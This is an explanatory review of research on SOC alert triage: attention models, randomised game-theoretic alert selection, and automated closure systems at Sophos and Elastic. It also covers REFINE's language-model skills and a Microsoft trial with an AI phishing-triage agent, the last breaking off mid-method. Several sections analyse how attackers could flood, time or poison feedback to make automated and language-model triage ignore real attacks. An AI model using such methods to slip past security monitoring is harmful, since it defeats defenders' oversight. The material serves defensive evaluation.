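In the earlier example, suppose an unresolved alert costs $1 and a correct decision earns $1, with no wrong decisions. Over 100 alerts, the net cost is about $90 if every alert is shown and about $67 if every fifth is shown. The score divides these by the number of reviews, which gives $0.90 and $3.37, so showing everything ranks first. When costs are counted per alert, showing every fifth remains the best choice however much an unresolved alert costs, provided that all alerts have the same costs and rewards. The case for an intermediate level of inattention is therefore less sensitive to costs than the paper suggests, but it depends just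 as heavily on the assumption about interruptions.

### How RADAMS learns what to hold back

RADAMS replaces the fixed rule with one that depends on the alert under review. It also simulates the analyst more realistically. New alerts do not always pull the analyst away, but the analyst becomes less efficient once too many arrive during a review. The analyst completes a review after doing enough effective work, where ten seconds at half efficiency count as five. Unfinished and unread alerts go into a queue for later, although a late response may no longer help.

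Whenever the analyst starts a review, RADAMS reads that alert's label and mutes between zero and three of the alerts that follow. The system does not know the attack rate or the analyst's attention span, so it learns from the outcomes of reviews by reinforcement learning. It uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run cost of each action for each label. After a review, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

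new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (cost just observed + γ × lowest estimate for the next label).

The learning rate α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of future costs. RADAMS usually takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, but it sometimes picks one at random to keep learning about the alternatives.

The simulation covered an industrial site where attackers targeted either data centres or the controllers of physical equipment. Each alert had high or low criticality, which was an imperfect sign of whether the attack was real. A new attack arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, depending on whether it and the previous attack were decoys. High-criticality real attacks took the longest to review, at 20 seconds on average. An unresolved alert cost $300, while identifying a real attack earned $500 if it targeted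 physical equipment and $100 if it targeted a data centre.

| Alert under review | Risk without muting | Risk with learned policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, low criticality | $1,377 | $1,153 | 16% |
| Physical, high criticality | $1,527 | $1,221 | 20% |
| Data centre, low criticality | $1,378 | $1,154 | 16% |
| Data centre, high criticality | $1,620 | $1,358 | 16% |

These amounts are discounted totals, not what a SOC would save in a day, and even the largest is less than the cost of six unresolved alerts.

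RADAMS learned to mute three alerts after every label. Three was the maximum, so this experiment cannot show whether muting more would have been better, and it does not confirm the U-shape. A fixed rule of always muting three would have matched the learned policy. The labels affected the policy only when Huang and Zhu raised the cost of an unresolved alert, which they varied up to $1,000. As the cost rose, RADAMS muted fewer alerts during low-criticality reviews, and eventually none, but it continued to mute three during high-criticality ones.

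### How the defence performed against larger floods

Huang and Zhu also gave the attacker a budget of $270 a day and assumed that a real attack cost $0.04 to launch. When a decoy cost a tenth as much, the risk score rose steadily with the share of decoys and was highest at 100%, when the attacker launched no real attacks. This confirms that the score measures the burden on analysts more than the danger of missing a real attack.

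RADAMS had no benefit once decoys made up more than 80% of attacks, and attackers seem most likely to choose such cheap, heavy floods. At exactly 80%, the budget allows about 24,000 attacks a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. Muting the next three alerts then gives the analyst only about 14 seconds before the next conspicuous one.

When a decoy cost half as much as a real attack, the attacker did best with a roughly equal mix of the two. Huang and Zhu also describe an attacker's dilemma, in which a higher attack rate does more damage but costs exponentially more. However, their budget formula makes the cost proportional to the rate.

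Muting also helped more when the simulated analyst lost focus more easily. It reduced the risk score by about $200 for an analyst whose efficiency began to fall with the first interruption, and by about $50 for one who could handle two interruptions without slowing down.

### Which numbers came from people

No SOC analyst took part in either study. The assumptions about people have different origins:

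| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Arrival and review times in RADAMS | Chosen with reference to earlier research on scheduling SOC work |
| Costs and rewards in RADAMS | Estimated from analysts' salaries and likely losses from attacks |
| Efficiency falls under overload | The Yerkes–Dodson law, a general result from psychology |
| Number of interruptions an analyst can tolerate | Assumed, then varied |
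| 100% and 90% accuracy in the basic model | Assumed |
| Cost of launching a decoy or real attack | Assumed |

The Yerkes–Dodson law holds that performance improves with moderate stress and declines when stress is too high. It takes its name from a 1908 study of how quickly mice formed habits. The pattern may well apply to analysts, but the law does not specify how many alerts overload an analyst, and the size of the benefit depended on that number.

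The review times in RADAMS suit quick sorting more than investigation. They are close to those in the *Cry Wolf* (2020) experiment, where 51 people each classified 50 alerts in a median of 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert. The 10 to 20 minutes in *SherAgent* are at least 30 times as long as the slowest average in RADAMS. If an alert arrived every ten seconds and each review took 15 minutes, about 90 alerts would arrive during a review, and muting three of them would make almost no difference.

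RADAMS also assumes that analysts never dismiss a real attack by mistake. If they are unsure after a full review, they leave the alert unresolved. The simulation therefore excludes errors like the one at 3CX, which reviewed the warnings and reached the wrong conclusion.

### Hiding among the muted alerts

Huang and Zhu varied the attack rate and the share of decoys, but they did not simulate an attacker who times the real attack to coincide with muting. A fixed muting rule is vulnerable to such timing. If the system shows every fifth alert and the attacker doesn't know where the cycle starts, a real attack has a 20% chance of appearing on the analyst's screen. An attacker who does know can reduce that chance to zero. During a heavy flood, the attacker causes most of the alerts, so keeping count of them may not be hard.

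The rule that RADAMS learned has a similar weakness, because it mutes whatever comes next regardless of how serious it looks. An attacker could trigger a decoy that the analyst is likely to open, then immediately launch the real attack. The attacker would have to guess when the review began, and the analyst might still notice a muted alert or find it later in the queue. Choosing alerts by their labels would create a different weakness, since attackers can also learn a SOC's priority order.

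The learning process would not necessarily correct this. RADAMS records the same $300 cost for an unread decoy as for an unread real attack, so if attackers moved all their real attacks into the muted positions, the immediate costs of muting would look the same as before. The system would need another source of information, such as a later investigation or regular checks of a random sample of muted alerts.

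Random selection removes the predictable gaps, but the analyst finishes fewer alerts. Suppose the system in the earlier example gives every alert an independent one-in-five chance of being highlighted, so that no position in the sequence is safe for the attacker. The analyst would finish about 11 of every 100 alerts instead of 16, because highlighted alerts would sometimes arrive close together. An analyst who finished each review without interruption and then picked at random from everything waiting would complete about 33, though some picks might come too late to help.

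### Experiments with people and later work

No published experiment seems to flood analysts with decoys and vary how many they see. The closest experiments predate the model. *Cry Wolf* gave participants sets of alerts in which either 50% or 86% were false alarms. However, the paper mainly presents the test platform and its alert data, and leaves the effect on performance to a separate publication.

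In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) had 124 students act as analysts using a university's real SOC equipment. The researchers injected two simulated attacks and compared a noisier alert configuration with a quieter one. Accuracy differed between the two configurations, which supports the idea that the mix of alerts affects how well people find attacks. But no opponent was trying to distract the students, and the experiment did not test whether hiding some alerts helps.

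Later research has added more theory than evidence. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023), a book, develops the same approach. It again recommends making some alerts less prominent and draws on existing findings from psychology and behavioural science.

In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) studied deliberate false alarms without a theory of attention. They simulated a team that handled alerts in order of arrival, spent exactly 30 seconds on each and always finished. When induced false alarms made up roughly 1% to 16% of the alerts, the wait for genuine ones rose from 56 to 154 seconds over a simulated hour.

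Ahsan and Liu also report that waits rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a simulated day. They call these figures averages but say elsewhere that they report cumulative waits, and an average of more than nine hours is implausible for a team that can handle slightly more alerts than arrive. The one-hour result is easier to interpret. Although it also involved no human participants, it shows that decoys can delay the response to a real attack even when analysts never lose concentration.

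## Choosing which alerts to investigate when the attacker adapts

Huang and Zhu varied the size of a decoy flood, but their attacker did not study the defence or adapt to it. Another group of researchers does not consider analysts' attention and asks which alerts a SOC should investigate if the attacker knows how it chooses. They propose making part of the choice at random.

### How an attacker exploits a fixed order

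As a made-up example, suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts of type A and 100 of type B each day, and analysts have time to investigate 100 in total. Each day, an attacker chooses a type and launches one attack, which raises one of the alerts of that type. A missed attack costs $100,000 if its alert is type A and $60,000 if it is type B. Analysts recognise any attack they investigate.

| Policy | Average loss from a type A attack | Average loss from a type B attack | Attacker's choice |
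|---|---|---|---|
| All of A, none of B | $0 | $60,000 | B |
| All of B, none of A | $100,000 | $0 | A |
| 100 alerts at random | $50,000 | $30,000 | A |
| A random 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B | $37,500 | $37,500 | either |

If analysts always investigate type A first because those attacks do more damage, an attacker who knows the order uses type B and always gets through. Picking alerts at random lowers the worst loss from $60,000 to $50,000, and weighting the random choice towards type A lowers it to $37,500. To find the best weighting, let *a* be the share of type A alerts that analysts investigate, which leaves time for a share 1 − *a* of type B. At the best weighting, the attacker does equally well with either type, so 100,000 × (1 − *a*) = 60,000 × *a*, which gives *a* = 0.625.

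The earlier escalation rule, *pL* > *c* + λ, assumes that the probability *p* depends only on the alert. When attackers adapt, *p* also depends on the SOC's policy. If analysts investigate only type A alerts, attackers move to type B and the type A alerts become harmless.

Random selection loses more than the strict order if the attacker doesn't adapt. Against an attacker who picks A or B by coin toss, the strict order loses $30,000 on average and the weighted policy loses $37,500.

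### Auditing hospital records in a random order

In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to employees who look at medical records without a legitimate reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff accessed records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, triggering more than 30,000 alerts.

A complete audit policy would have to specify what to investigate for every possible combination of alert counts. Yan and colleagues used a simpler policy that chooses a priority order at random and sets a fixed cap on the time spent on each alert type. The caps stop a common alert type from using up the whole budget. Employees know the policy, including its probabilities. They decide whether to view a record, and which one, by weighing the gain from an undetected violation against the penalty if an auditor catches them.

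The researchers tested the policy on simulated violations by 50 employees, using alert volumes from the hospital's logs. The policy did better than random orders, random caps and a fixed order that put the most damaging violations first. The fixed order tended to do very poorly because employees could predict it. With a budget of 90 audits, enough for less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, the learned policy deterred every simulated employee.

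That result depends on gains and penalties that the researchers chose. Deterrence is also more plausible for a hospital employee, who can lose their job, than for an outside intruder, who may lose only the effort spent on the attack.

### A game over many rounds

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) drops the fixed caps and orders. Its defender can respond to the alerts that arrive, and the game continues over many rounds. In each round, normal activity first raises false alerts. The attacker sees them and launches attacks, which raise more alerts. The defender then decides how many alerts of each type to investigate, and analysts pick that many at random from each type.

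| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per round | *B*, for investigations | *D*, for attacks |
| Cost of each action | *C*, which depends on the alert type | *E*, which depends on the attack |
| What they see | How many uninvestigated alerts there are of each type | The same counts, plus which attacks are under way and which alerts they raised |
| What they know about the other side | The attacker's budget and costs | The defender's policy and past investigations, but not the current random choice |

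An attack succeeds if analysts investigate none of its alerts in that round. The defender then loses an amount *L* that depends on the attack, and the attacker gains the same amount. Investigating any one of an attack's alerts stops it, so analysts never dismiss a real attack by mistake, as in RADAMS.

If analysts investigate *n* of the *N* alerts of one type, and *S* of those alerts come from an attack, the attack escapes with a probability of about

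(1 − *n*/*N*)^*S*.

In the intrusion experiment, for example, a web attack raised six alerts of a type that also produced about 1,600 false alerts per round. Analysts would need to investigate about 175 alerts of that type to have a 50% chance of catching the attack. A port scan, which probes a machine for open services, raised 320 alerts of the same type, so investigating ten would catch it about 84% of the time. The defender can therefore save effort by looking for noisy attacks in the alert types where they raise many alerts relative to false ones, and use more effort on quiet attacks.

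### Finding a policy by repeated best responses

The solution method is called a double oracle algorithm. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best response to the other. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each side a simple starting policy, such as spreading its budget evenly.
2. Calculate the average loss for every pairing of the two sides' policies. Use linear programming to find the random mix of policies that gives each side its best guaranteed result in this restricted game.
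3. Train a new defender policy against the attacker's current mix, and a new attacker policy against the defender's.
4. If either new policy improves on that side's current result, add it to the side's set and return to step 2. Stop when neither side gains.

The two-type example shows why this works. Suppose the defender starts with only "investigate A" and the attacker with only "attack with A". The attacker gains by switching to B, so "attack with B" joins the attacker's set. The defender's best response is then "investigate B", which joins the defender's set. With two policies on each side, the solution is for the defender to investigate A with probability 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%. Neither side can improve on that, so the algorithm stops.

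The full game has far too many possible actions to find best responses by inspection, so Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained two neural networks for each side, an actor and a critic. The actor takes what the player can observe and produces an action. The defender's action is the share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's is the probability of launching each attack. The critic estimates the long-run value of that action, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. At the start of each training episode, the program draws the opponent's strategy from the other side's current mix.

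The process usually converged in fewer than 15 rounds of adding policies. This doesn't prove that the result is optimal, because the algorithm stops when its training method finds no better response, and a stronger method might still find one. The algorithm's training method also produced the main attacker in the tests, so the reported losses could understate those a more capable attacker would cause.

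### Results for intrusions and card fraud

For the intrusion case, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, on recorded network traffic that contained known attacks. They multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to represent a larger network. For the fraud case, they used credit card transactions and a detector they trained themselves.

| | Intrusion detection | Card fraud |
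|---|---|---|
| Average false alerts per half-hour round | 91,800 | 96 |
| Investigations per round | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |
| Loss under the learned policy | about 50% lower than with an even spread | typically at least 25% lower than every baseline |
| Extra loss from misjudging the attacker's budget | about 5% | under 10% |

Suricata's built-in priorities did considerably worse than spreading the budget evenly. In the experiment, the highest-priority alert types produced about 48,100 false alerts per round, so a SOC that followed the priorities would never reach anything lower. Four of the seven attacks raised only lower-priority alerts. An attacker with 120 minutes per round could carry out two of these, a web attack and Heartbleed (which reads data from a server's memory), in 82 minutes and be practically certain that no one would investigate either.

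The fraud case also included two earlier game-based methods, GAIN (from 2017) and RIO (from the hospital study). Both sometimes did worse than an even spread. They set priorities before the day's alerts arrive and plan for only one round, whereas the attacker in this test could adapt from round to round.

The researchers tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker's budget. In the intrusion case, they trained the defender to expect a budget of 120, then gave the attacker 60 or 180. In the fraud case, the defender expected 2 and the attacker had 1 or 3. The learned policy still had the lowest loss in both cases. Underestimating the budget was the safer mistake for fraud, adding less than 3% to the loss, but overestimating appeared slightly better for intrusions, so there is no general rule about which way to err.

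When the fraudster simply chose the most damaging attacks, RIO's loss was 8% lower than the learned policy's with a small investigation budget and 13% lower with a large one. As in the two-type example, planning for an attacker who adapts can lead to greater losses when the real one doesn't. But with the large budget, an adaptive attacker could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse.

Tong and colleagues left the study of errors in the other inputs to future work. A SOC would need to estimate how many alerts each attack raises, and a new kind of attack might not match any in its list. The researchers also removed one of the eight original attacks because it raised no alerts, so the reported losses don't include it.

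The size of the intrusion budget is another reason for caution. Investigating 1,000 alerts in half an hour would require 500 analysts if each investigation took 15 minutes. Eleven analysts could do it at the 19 seconds per alert in the *Cry Wolf* experiment, but the assumption that they always recognise an attack would then be much less believable.

### SAC-AP: a different way to learn best responses

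*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) keeps the same game and the double oracle algorithm but replaces the reinforcement learning method with soft actor-critic. This method adds a reward for varied actions, which encourages the program to explore more options during training. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, which reduces the risk of overrating an action.

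| Investigation budget | Reduction in loss compared with the 2019 method |
|---|---|
| Fraud: 10 | 20.5% |
| Fraud: 20 | 14.6% |
| Fraud: 30 | 7.2% |
| Intrusion: 500 | 20.8% |
| Intrusion: 1,000 | 17.1% |
| Intrusion: 1,500 | 4.5% |

The benefit was largest when analysts could investigate the fewest alerts. The paper's headline reduction of up to 30% comes from one intrusion test in which the defender expected an attack budget of 120 but the attacker had 60. When the attacker had 180, the reduction was 11.8%.

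These gains suggest that the 2019 method had not found the best policies. However, Chavali and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train both the attacker and the defender, and they measured the loss when the two played against each other. If the 2019 policies faced attackers trained by the 2019 method, some of the difference could come from weaker attackers instead of better defenders. Testing both sets of defender policies against the strongest attacker from either method would settle this.

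### Respecting workload limits without an adaptive attacker

Research on learning to defer also addresses limited human capacity. A learning-to-defer system decides which cases to handle automatically and which to pass to a person, based on whether the system or the person is more likely to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, which assigns suspected fraud cases to a team of analysts.

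DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates whether a case is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Training gives more weight to expensive mistakes, because approving a fraudulent bank account usually costs more than rejecting a legitimate one.

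Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts whose error rates depended on the case details. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud cost one unit, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 cases with DeCCaF, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 with the classifier alone. In another scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

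DeCCaF models analysts more realistically than the alert games do, because it accounts for their mistakes and differences in skill. But it models attackers less realistically, since the applications stay the same however it assigns them. Fraudsters might learn which applications are approved automatically and submit more like them. The past decisions used for training would show this only after the fraudsters had changed their behaviour.

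Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each analyst a random set of cases, so that managers can compare performance fairly and retrain the system. Random cases could also reveal attackers who have adapted, if they include some that the system would normally handle itself.

Newer work on alert triage can have the same limitation. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi, 2026) treats triage as a decision under limited capacity. At the main setting, a policy trained on recorded alerts escalated almost no benign alerts, while one alternative escalated 4.1% of them. But recorded alerts cannot show how an attacker would respond to the new policy.

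### Later games and use in SOCs

Some later research applies similar games to other security decisions. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) models a defender who sees only intrusion alerts and must decide how to respond, while the attacker sees everything. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the defender decides how strict to make the security controls along an attacker's possible routes. Stricter controls slow attackers but inconvenience legitimate users. The paper finds that assuming the attacker follows a simple rule can leave the defender much worse off, because a real attacker can switch routes. This finding supports planning for adaptive attackers, though neither paper tests which alerts analysts should read.

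It is unclear whether any SOC uses a game-based policy to choose alerts. The studies by Yan, Tong, Chavali and their colleagues all tested policies in simulations built from recorded data, not with working analysts. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes prioritisation by rules, fuzzy logic, risk scores and machine learning, and notes that commercial products also assign risk or priority scores. Even a sophisticated model can produce scores that put alerts in a predictable order.

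A SOC could adopt part of the idea without solving a game by reserving some investigations for randomly chosen alerts below its usual cut-off. In the two-type example, moving 10 of the 100 investigations from A to B would reduce the worst average loss from $60,000 to $54,000. The SOC would need to move 37 or 38 to get the full benefit. It would not need to keep the policy secret, because even an attacker who knows the probabilities cannot predict which alerts analysts will pick that day.

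## Systems in use that close alerts without an analyst

Sophos and Elastic both use systems that close some alerts before any analyst sees them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the triage system at Sophos, which runs SOCs for other organisations. The system predicts what analysts would do with a new alert from what they did with similar ones. Sophos already sends analysts a random sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise close. Elastic, which sells search and security software, combines fixed queries with language models in its own SOC.

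### AACT: following analysts' past decisions

AACT treats two alerts as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they involve the same user, machine or other entity at the same customer. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. For alerts that report the same kind of behaviour, it calculates this both for the customer concerned and across all customers. It also uses the time since the customer last had that kind of alert.

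A classifier uses these figures to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. AACT closes alerts whose probability is below a chosen threshold and ranks the rest for analysts. Because the figures change as analysts work, the system can adapt without constant retraining. For instance, if analysts find that someone has stolen an account, later alerts about that account get a higher priority.

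The training data came from six months of Sophos alerts, 1,202,868 in total, of which analysts investigated 161,886. AACT was already in use and had closed 728,834, which the researchers removed so that the model would not learn from its own decisions. In tests on the remaining 474,034, AACT could close 34% of alerts while missing 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated.

These tests could not detect attacks among the removed alerts, because an alert that AACT closes never gets the investigation that would identify it as an attack. All 161,886 investigated alerts therefore remained in the data after the removal.

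### How Sophos looks for missed attacks

In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%, based on the sample that Sophos sends to analysts. If the mix of alerts was the same as in the training period, about 417,000 alerts deserved investigation, and AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them.

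The researchers say that is less than one missed alert a week per customer. All but two of the missed alerts came from security events that had also produced other alerts, so AACT probably missed far fewer attack cases than attack alerts.

The estimate depends on the judgment of the analysts who review the sample. They count a closed alert as a miss if they think it deserved an investigation, so if they make the same mistake as AACT, they count the closure as correct, as a review like the one at 3CX would have done.

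The sample gives each category of alert an equal share, so rare categories get some attention. Suppose analysts check ten closures from each category. An attack alert has a 50% chance of being checked in a category with 20 closures, but only a 0.1% chance in one with 10,000. An attacker who knows this would choose the common category. That category also affects the overall miss rate most, but even if ten checks there found no missed attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

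### Training AACT to ignore an alert

The share of a category's alerts that the customer's analysts investigated had the most influence on AACT's decisions. An attacker with some access to the customer's network could try to lower this rate by repeatedly setting off harmless alerts of that category. For example, if analysts investigated five of last week's ten alerts, the rate is 50%. If the attacker adds 90 harmless alerts and analysts dismiss them all, the rate falls to 5%, and AACT becomes more likely to close the alert from the real attack.

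This could happen quickly, because Sophos analysts triage most alerts within 1 to 16 minutes and AACT's counts are at most five minutes out of date. However, Sophos removes duplicate alerts before they reach AACT, and the monthly and all-customer rates change more slowly. The evaluation did not test this attack, so it is unclear how many harmless alerts an attacker would need.

An attacker might also benefit from having no history. When AACT has no past decisions about a user or category, it sets the investigation rate to zero, which is also the rate for a user or category whose alerts analysts have always dismissed. The model can partly distinguish the two cases because it also uses how recently the category appeared. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a more principled starting estimate is possible.

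A safer option is to send unfamiliar alerts to a person. The researchers also tested an older system, DeepCase, which gives no verdict on alerts that are too unlike earlier ones. On a public set of simulated attacks, it left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts without a verdict, and 75% of those came from attacks. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) criticise purely statistical triage more generally because it can fail on new patterns and needs a large, well-maintained history.

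Analysts' mistakes can have the same effect as an attacker's decoys. If analysts wrongly dismiss the first alerts from a new attack, AACT gives later alerts of that kind a lower score. Since AACT also uses the rate across all customers, a mistake about one customer's alerts can affect the scores of other customers' alerts.

### Elastic: queries first, then language models

Elastic describes its pipeline as follows:

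1. Fixed queries look for known harmless explanations. For alerts about an internet address, up to 16 queries check whether the address belongs to the company. If any query finds a match, the pipeline closes the alert.
2. More queries gather context from over 20 sources, including whether analysts recently marked the same alert as a false positive.
3. A language-model agent gives a verdict and rates its confidence as high or low. The pipeline closes the alert if the verdict is a high-confidence false positive.
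4. Specialised agents investigate the remaining alerts, and a final agent writes a verdict for the analyst.

Elastic says this reduces a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes, and that closing an alert at the third step typically takes less than a minute. It also compared two versions of its system, and reports a cost of $0.69 per alert for specialised agents and $3.42 for a single agent with many skills. All these figures come from Elastic, which sells the software that the pipeline runs on.

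The fixed queries are predictable and take little computing power, and instructions hidden in a log have no effect on them. But an attacker who learns what they check can satisfy them every time. Elastic's published example closes an alert if someone made a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours, without checking that this person is the user named in the alert. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop, or who shares an office network address with employees, could therefore pass. The query is only an example, so Elastic's full workflow may be stricter, and its engineers choose which detection rules use which checks.

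Each added query also creates another chance of closing an alert about a real attack, since one match is enough to close an alert. If each of 16 queries had an independent 1% chance of wrongly matching an attack, there would be a 15% chance that at least one did. Requiring two unrelated matches would reduce that risk, but the pipeline would close fewer harmless alerts.

### What 92% accuracy measures

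In a later post, Elastic reports that it raised its agents' accuracy from 60% to 92% by giving them more context, without changing models. The agents now receive instructions written for each detection rule, information about the employee, and how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days.

Accuracy here means agreement with the analyst's reason for closing the case, so it is a poor measure of missed attacks. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. A system that called all 50 alerts false positives would be 96% accurate and miss both attacks.

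The agents' verdicts can also influence the analysts' answers. Analysts can now press a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case. The agent that studies past cases is instructed that the analyst's chosen result "should be seen as the truth". If an analyst approves a wrong verdict without checking it carefully, the system will treat that verdict as confirmed by a human the next time the rule fires. Sophos avoids the most direct form of this problem by excluding AACT's own closures from training. Elastic says its analysts double-check the AI summary before closing a case, but the record looks much the same however carefully they check.

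The 92% accuracy figure covers only alerts that became cases. The pipeline in Elastic's first post closes some alerts at the query stage and others after the first agent judges them to be false positives with high confidence. It opens no case for either group. If the later system works the same way, the 92% excludes both groups. Elastic would need people to review a sample of these closures to estimate how many attacks they contain.

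Even with sampling, a SOC can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a system closes 9,000 alerts a month, and nine come from attacks. If analysts check 300 closed alerts at random, they have a 74% chance of finding none of the nine. The check would take 75 hours at 15 minutes per alert, and finding none would rule out only a miss rate above about 1%, or 90 wrongly closed alerts a month. Searching past closures whenever analysts confirm an attack would probably find more errors for the same effort, but only for attacks that somebody eventually detects.

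### REFINE: rewriting the criteria

AACT learns from analysts by updating numbers, whereas REFINE rewrites a text document, called a skill, that tells a language model how to judge one type of alert. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested this approach in *REFINE* on alerts from a large company's SOC.

A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. It then revises the draft in small batches, focusing on alerts that the previous version misjudged, especially missed threats. REFINE deploys a version only if it escalates every alert that analysts escalated among the 100. If no version does, analysts keep handling the alerts.

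In one run, the alerts were about programs trying to read stored passwords. The first draft caught all eight threats but escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision that trusted certain local software was more accurate overall but missed two threats. REFINE then tightened the conditions for trusting a program, and the final version caught all eight threats and was 91% accurate.

Those conditions gave considerable weight to a valid digital signature and installation in the vendor's usual folder, neither of which would have distinguished the compromised 3CX app from a safe version. Eight threats is also a very small sample. Catching all eight would be consistent with missing up to 31% of similar threats, even if REFINE had not selected the version that did best on them.

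Chen and colleagues then tested the skills on 150 later alerts of each type. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy and recall figures, which are averages over three runs.

| Type of alert | Threats in the later set | Recall | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Password theft | 19 | 100% | 47% |
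| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 98% |

For suspicious programs, REFINE missed about 12 of the 60 threats, a recall of about 80%. The same language model without any learned instructions had 77% recall, while two other learning methods had 49% and 58%. Feedback from analysts can therefore make a triage system worse at finding new threats, even when the system matches past decisions more closely.

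After deployment, analysts check a sample of closed alerts. If they find a missed threat, or if accuracy falls significantly, REFINE writes a new skill from recent decisions. It discards old examples because the company's standards may have changed.

### What an attacker could gain from the feedback

Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or labels used for learning, and they do not consider attackers who exploit gaps in the finished skill. The following discussion is therefore inferred from the design.

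An attacker could try to establish a harmless explanation in advance. They might repeatedly run a legitimate administration tool until analysts grow used to dismissing its alerts, then use the same tool in the attack. Each dismissal would make REFINE more likely to add an exception. The attacker may be able to tell whether this is working without seeing the skill, because if the activity stops prompting responses, such as a password reset, analysts or the system have probably started to ignore it.

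The requirement to catch every known threat makes this harder. If even one of the 100 alerts shows the tool in a real attack, REFINE cannot deploy a skill that closes that alert. The requirement does not help if analysts dismissed the real attack by mistake. REFINE then counts the alert as harmless, and its accuracy improves when it closes similar ones.

The same requirement could help an attacker who wants to overload analysts. Suppose the attacker gets analysts to escalate one alert that looks almost identical to a common harmless type. If the model cannot distinguish that alert from the harmless ones, it must escalate every alert of that type or leave them all to people. One misleading label could therefore create a lot of work, whereas hiding an attack requires every similar example in the set to have a harmless label.

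REFINE relearns from recent alerts, so it may drop a lesson about a technique that has not appeared for a while, and an attacker could wait for this to happen. Keeping a small permanent set of confirmed attacks would prevent this, but Chen and colleagues decided against it because some of the examples would become outdated. Engineers could instead set firm limits, before the model runs, on what the system may close, and analysts could review each new exception. The skills are short enough for people to read, at roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments).

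### How much authority organisations give these systems

Most evidence of systems closing alerts comes from the organisations that built them. Besides AACT, *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes a filter, used by thousands of customers, for alerts from individual machines. Microsoft has also deployed an agent that triages reported phishing emails. Surveys cover more organisations but describe their practices less precisely. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells automated investigation software.

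| Source | Type of evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turcotte and colleagues | Operator's measurement | Alerts closed automatically | 61% |
| *Carbon Filter* | Developers' report | Reduction in false alerts | at least 82% |
| Elastic | Operator's report | Cases that AI may close on its own | 12% |
| Kelly | Vendor survey | Respondents using AI in full production | 39% |
| Kelly | Vendor survey | Respondents using AI for autonomous investigations | 39% |

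Elastic could be closing much more than 12% of all its alerts without an analyst, because alerts that its queries close never become cases. The 12% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Elastic gives AI less authority than Sophos does. The survey figures count organisations, not alerts. A system can also investigate an alert autonomously but leave the decision to a person, as most of the teams using AI in Prophet Security's 2026 survey required.

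Default settings are another sign of caution. In the version Elastic sells, automatic closure is off until the customer enables it, and then applies only to false positives above a confidence threshold the customer sets. Cisco recommends separately tracking the share of alerts handled without a person and the rate at which the system agrees with analysts, and never letting the share handled without a person get ahead of the agreement rate. This is sensible, but the agreement rate cannot reveal attacks that both the system and the analysts dismiss.

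## Microsoft's randomized trial of analysts working with a triage agent

An experiment that gives similar cases to analysts with and without an AI's advice can measure how far they defer to it, which Elastic's case records cannot show. Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, describes such an experiment in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. It tested a Microsoft product that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious.

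### Three groups, one kind of queue

The trial's 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. This total excludes 13 people who scored below 40%, and Bono says leaving them out does not change the overall pattern. Each analyst read 25 emails and marked each as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 82 of the 93 harmless and 11 malicious.

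The agent classified all 93 emails correctly, including the 11 malicious ones. Catching 11 out of 11 is consistent with missing up to 24% of similar emails, and Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples put the agent's precision and recall close to 80%. Because the agent made no errors on these 93 emails, Bono had to create some to see how analysts would respond. He changed the agent's verdict on ten malicious emails to non-malicious and attached a plausible explanation. He made the reverse change on five non-malicious emails.

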